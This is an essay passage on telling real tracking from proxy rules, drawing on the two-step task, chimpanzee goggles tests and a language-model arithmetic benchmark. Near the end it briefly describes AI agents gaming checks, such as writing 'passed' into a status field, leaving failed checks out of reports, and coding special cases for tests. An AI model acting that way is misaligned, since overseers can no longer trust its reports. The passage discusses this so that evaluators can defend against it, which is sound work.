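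On each trial, a person chooses between two options, A and B, and arrives in one of two states, red or blue. Option A leads to red 70% of the time and to blue otherwise, while B does the reverse. In either state, the person makes another choice, which may pay money. The chances of payment change slowly throughout the experiment.

The informative trials are those with a rare transition. If someone chooses A, unexpectedly arrives in blue, and gets paid, a simple habit makes them more likely to choose A again, because it strengthens whatever came before a reward. A planner switches to B, because blue is now worth more and B usually leads there. A planner's tendency to repeat a choice therefore depends on the combination of payment and transition, while under a simple habit it depends only on the payment.

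Daw and colleagues found both patterns in 17 people who each did about 200 trials. When they fitted a model that mixed the two strategies, the median weight was 61% for habit and 39% for planning.

The task needs this gate because an agent's success rate doesn't show which strategy it uses. In simulations in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015), the best version of the habit earned a reward on 55.8% of trials and the best planner on 55.7%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found in simulations that planning does not improve performance in the original task.

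Akam and colleagues then showed that agents can produce the planner's pattern without ever predicting where an option will lead. They mostly used a simplified task, like those researchers were developing for animals, with larger differences between good and bad options.

| Simulated agent | How it chooses | What tells it apart from a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Simple habit | Repeats options that were followed by a reward | A corrected analysis removes the pattern |
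| Reward-as-cue | After a reward in red or no reward in blue, chooses A; otherwise chooses B | Only the latest trial affects its choice |
| Latent-state | Estimates from past trials which state currently pays more, then chooses the option that goes with it | Only a comparison of detailed models, fitted to a large amount of data |

The simple habit produced the pattern because trials were correlated. An agent that already strongly prefers the better option is more likely to choose it, to see a common transition followed by a reward, and to choose it again. In the analysis, this existing preference looked like an effect of the latest trial. Other researchers had already proposed a correction that solved this problem.

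The other two agents are harder to rule out because they use a real regularity in the task. A reward in red usually means that red is the better state and A is the better choice, so an agent can learn to choose A after a reward in red without knowing what A does. The state where the agent was last rewarded has the same role as the lamp.

The latent-state agent tracks which state gives more reward, but it doesn't choose by predicting where each option leads, as the word "planning" implies. An experimenter can test whether choices depend on such predictions by changing where the options lead. Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021) did this with 17 mice in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. From time to time, they swapped which option usually led to the left port and which to the right. In this version, a fixed rule for making the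 next choice based on where the last reward came from no longer works. The mice behaved very differently than in a version with fixed transitions, and the model that best fitted their behaviour in the changing version included both planning and habit.

Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, kept the transitions fixed and could not tell from the choices of 18 highly trained mice which strategy they used, because modified versions of the planner and the latent-state agent both fitted the choices well. They therefore recorded the activity of dopamine neurons. When one port was likely to give a reward, the other was unlikely to, so an animal that had understood this should expect less from the lower port after a reward at the upper one. A standard planner learns the value of each port separately, so a reward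 at one wouldn't change its estimate for the other. The dopamine response to the other port fell after a reward, as the latent-state account predicts. This is good evidence against the standard planner, though a planner that represented how the two ports were related would presumably show the same response.

These results don't overturn the original study. Akam, Costa and Dayan doubted that such rules explain most of the human data, because people did only about 200 trials and had learned the structure of the task beforehand. An agent would need to see many reversals to learn the rules. The choice pattern may therefore be decent evidence of planning in a briefly trained person but poor evidence in a mouse with weeks of practice. The probability that a non-tracker passes a gate depends on how the agent was trained as well as on the gate itself.

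### Reading minds or reading behaviour

A similar dispute in ape research is further from being settled. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* describes a well-known kind of experiment in which a subordinate chimpanzee watches someone hide food in a space it shares with a dominant one. The subordinate is more likely to approach the food later if the dominant chimpanzee didn't see it being hidden. Some researchers concluded that chimpanzees understand what others have seen.

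Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argued that experiments like this can't support that conclusion. They accept that chimpanzees learn regularities in how others behave, but hold that assuming they also think about mental states makes the explanation neither more powerful nor simpler. The subordinate might follow a rule such as "a dominant that was facing the food will go for it". What an animal can see nearly always matches where its eyes and body point, so the direction of its face is a proxy for what it sees. Critics call the use of such rules behaviour reading, as opposed to mind-reading.

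The goggles test was designed to separate the two. Karg (2015) traces it to a proposal that Cecilia Heyes made in 1998 and that Povinelli and Vonk later refined. The ape first tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles, which look the same from outside except for the colour of their rims, and finds that it can see through only one pair. Then two people each put on a pair, and the experimenter observes which of them the ape treats as able to see. The ape has never watched anyone else wear the goggles, so it could not have learned how wearers behave.

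Researchers have given chimpanzees three versions of this test, using goggles or screens, and the chimpanzees passed only the one in which they competed with a person. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result for dogs. A later experiment recorded where apes looked while they watched a video. In the video, an actor saw someone put an object under one of two boxes. After the actor went behind a barrier, the object was moved and then taken away. All the apes saw the same video, but some had learned from their own experience that the barrier was opaque and others that it was translucent. Only the apes that had learned it was opaque looked towards the box where the actor would wrongly expect the object to be.

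Henley and Povinelli reply that even this result doesn't require mind-reading. They write out the ape's supposed reasoning and delete every step that refers to what the actor sees or knows. The remaining steps still predict where the ape will look. Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, argues that the goggles test is open to the objection Povinelli and Vonk raised against earlier tests. An ape might, for example, have noticed that it couldn't reach for things with the red-rimmed goggles on, and expect the same of anyone else who wears them. Andrews would rather test whether apes look for explanations when someone behaves strangely. Looking back after 20 years, Povinelli writes that the earlier optimism about experiments "requires considerable dampening".

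### Whether the regress ends

Tests can make progress even if critics can always find a new rule that fits the latest result, because a rule proposed after a result starts with less credibility than the rule it replaces. Suppose that before a goggles test, mind-reading has a probability of 0.5, the simple facing rule 0.45, and a more complicated rule about goggles 0.05. The ape passes. The probability of this result was 0.8 under both mind-reading and the complicated rule, but 0.1 under the simple rule. By Bayes' rule, the probability of mind-reading rises to 0.82 and that of the complicated rule to only 0.08.

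The critic is right that the test can't separate mind-reading from the complicated rule, since it left the odds between them at ten to one. But it nearly eliminated the simple rule, which was the main alternative. If the complicated and simple rules had had prior probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the same result would have raised the probability of mind-reading only to 0.55. Much of the dispute is therefore about how plausible the complicated rule was before the test, which the test can't determine.

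One argument for giving such rules a low probability is that a shared internal state would need fewer connections. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* describes the psychologist Andrew Whiten's "intervening variable" proposal as the nearest thing to a criterion that both sides could accept. In this proposal, an animal may connect many cues to many responses through a single internal state. With five cues and four responses, separate rules would need 20 connections, but a shared state needs only nine. This is a good argument that there is a shared state, but a weaker argument that the state represents seeing, because it might represent something like "has a clear line to the food". Heyes (2015) is more hopeful than Povinelli, and suggests combining the goggles method with lifeless control objects and with species that are unlikely to read minds. If those species also pass,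 the test doesn't require mind-reading.

The regress doesn't seem to be a problem when each objection names a rival specific enough to test, as in the two-step task. Akam, Costa and Dayan described exactly how the latent-state agent would choose, so later researchers knew what to change. No experiment could answer the objection that some unspecified rule could always produce the result, because that objection is compatible with every result. An evaluator can give it about as much weight as they give Block's machine.

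The regress also ends sooner for claims about tracking than for claims about minds. An ape tracks what a competitor can see if its rules lead it to the right action whenever someone changes what the competitor can see, whether or not the ape has the concept of seeing.

### When a capable agent fails the gate

An agent can also fail a test even though it tracks the variables its actions depend on. Linguists distinguish competence (what someone knows) from performance (what they do on a given occasion). Tiredness or a poor memory can limit performance. The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone has applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. A machine that fails a test designed for people may lack the ability, or may have it but be unable to show it under the test's conditions.

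The two-step task has this problem too. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) shows that people who plan with a mistaken idea of the task can look as if they are acting partly out of habit. With more detailed instructions, people's choices showed little or no sign of simple habit, so some of what earlier studies measured as habit may have been confusion. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a study of people with alcohol use disorder, used detailed instructions and a corrected analysis to guard against errors in both directions, but it still lists the possibility of other strategies as a limitation.

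Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, measured how much the conditions of a test can matter for language models. Each question gives three people's points, lists three to seven changes, and asks for one person's final total. For example, Leo has 15 points, gets 2 from Carol, loses 2 and then loses 3, so he ends with 12. The standard version allows only 16 tokens (short pieces of text) for the answer, which leaves little room to write out intermediate steps, and the answer must contain exactly one number. The researchers gave the same 60 questions to 18 models under different conditions:

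| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 16 tokens, answer must contain exactly one number | 31.7% |
| 512 tokens, answer must contain exactly one number | 31.7% |
| 512 tokens, last number counts as the answer | 50.9% |
| As above, with an instruction to write out the steps and put the answer on the last line | 88.0% |

Low scores had different causes in different models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got none of the 60 right in the standard version because it ran out of tokens every time. With 512 tokens, it got all 60 right when the last number was scored as its answer, but none when the answer could contain only one number, because it showed its working. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, got 11 right under each of the first three conditions and 57 under the last, so it seems to have needed the written steps.

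After Sonnet failed, an evaluator who assumed the pass rates from the joint-scoring example would lower the probability that it tracks the totals from 0.5 to 0.18. But if a format rule makes every agent of a certain kind fail, their failure is not evidence about whether they track the totals.

A control can help separate the two causes. Hou and colleagues also asked questions in the same format about people whose points never changed, so failures on these questions can't come from losing track of changes. Llama-3.3-70B got 53 of 60 right, but only 4 of 60 on matching questions where the points did change, so its trouble was clearly with the changes. On average, though, the 18 models got only 38% to 52% of the control questions right, mostly because they ran out of tokens.

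The two conditions test different claims, because writing down each total removes the need to keep it in mind. The 88.0% score with notes therefore doesn't show the models' true ability, or that the 31.7% score without them is a mistake. The higher figure is more relevant to a company whose agent can always write notes. The models also have real limits without notes. When there were 100 changes, 329 of 360 answers contained exactly one number, as instructed, and only three were correct. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

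Gates in working systems can also be too strict. Im tested gates that checked an agent's evidence before it could change the database. In the episodes Im traced, the summary given to the gates didn't include the order's status or mention that the customer had proved their identity, so the gates rejected valid requests. The gates also didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes, which occurred in 11.1% of episodes without gates. When given the company's rules, the strongest judge caught all 11 forbidden changes that annotators had confirmed, but it also marked most of the correct episodes as failures.

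*Bounded Loops* reports that gate designers document where their gates are too permissive but overlook where they are too strict. This is understandable, because designers are usually thinking about bad work that might get through. The paper recommends measuring a gate against defects that its designer didn't write. It makes sense to also test it on good work that its designer didn't anticipate, such as runs in which capable agents use unexpected methods.

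### Training against a published gate

Once a gate is public, developers can train agents to pass it, either deliberately or by choosing whichever version scores best. Kalaitzidis argues that a system optimised against a simplified test learns to succeed under that test's conditions, and that the difference between this and the real ability appears only outside them.

If training raises the non-trackers' chance of passing the gate from 0.1 to 0.7, a joint pass increases the probability of tracking from 0.5 to only 0.53, instead of 0.89. Selection alone can weaken the evidence to a similar degree. A developer who builds 20 versions of a non-tracker, each with an independent 0.1 chance of passing, has an 88% chance that at least one passes. An evaluator who sees only the winning version can't correct for this without knowing how many others there were.

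An agent that can influence its own verdict can pass without tracking the relevant variables or even a proxy for them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that a controller separate from the agent run the checks and decide whether to release the result. Otherwise, the agent could write "passed" in a status field or leave failed checks out of its report.

Training on a gate can produce the ability the gate tests for. If separate coin tosses decide where the crate goes and which lamp is lit, and nothing else reveals the crate's location, the robot can learn to pass only by learning to find the crate. But if another cue would also let it pass, such as the forklift's tyre marks, the robot will learn to use that cue as readily as it learned to use the lamp.

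Fresh variants help because an agent can't have learned the answers to questions that didn't exist during its training. The evaluator can keep the variants private, use each one once, and compare the results with those on the published gate. A tracker should do about equally well on both. A much lower score on the variants suggests the agent learned something peculiar to the published version, as the coding agent in Cherep and colleagues' example does when it writes special cases for the tests it has to pass.

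A new variant of a test has to change what an agent that doesn't track the variables might rely on. In the two-step task, reversing the transitions disrupted an agent that had learned a rule from the place of the last reward. New colours or symbols wouldn't have done so once the agent had worked out which was which. Hou and colleagues' program can generate any number of new questions about points, but the order of the changes never affects the final total. A model could therefore answer them all by adding up one person's gains and losses at the end, without keeping a running total. The researchers also asked for a person's points partway through the list, to find out whether a model can report the totals along the way. Even these answers can't show that the model kept a running total, because the whole list stays visible and the model can work out each total afresh.

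After replacing a gate, the evaluator also no longer knows how often trackers and non-trackers pass. The new version may be unintentionally stricter than the old one. Before using it on an unknown robot, the evaluator can try it on one robot built to look for the crate and another built to follow the lamp. This gives a rough estimate of both pass rates, but only for the kinds of non-tracker that somebody has thought to build.
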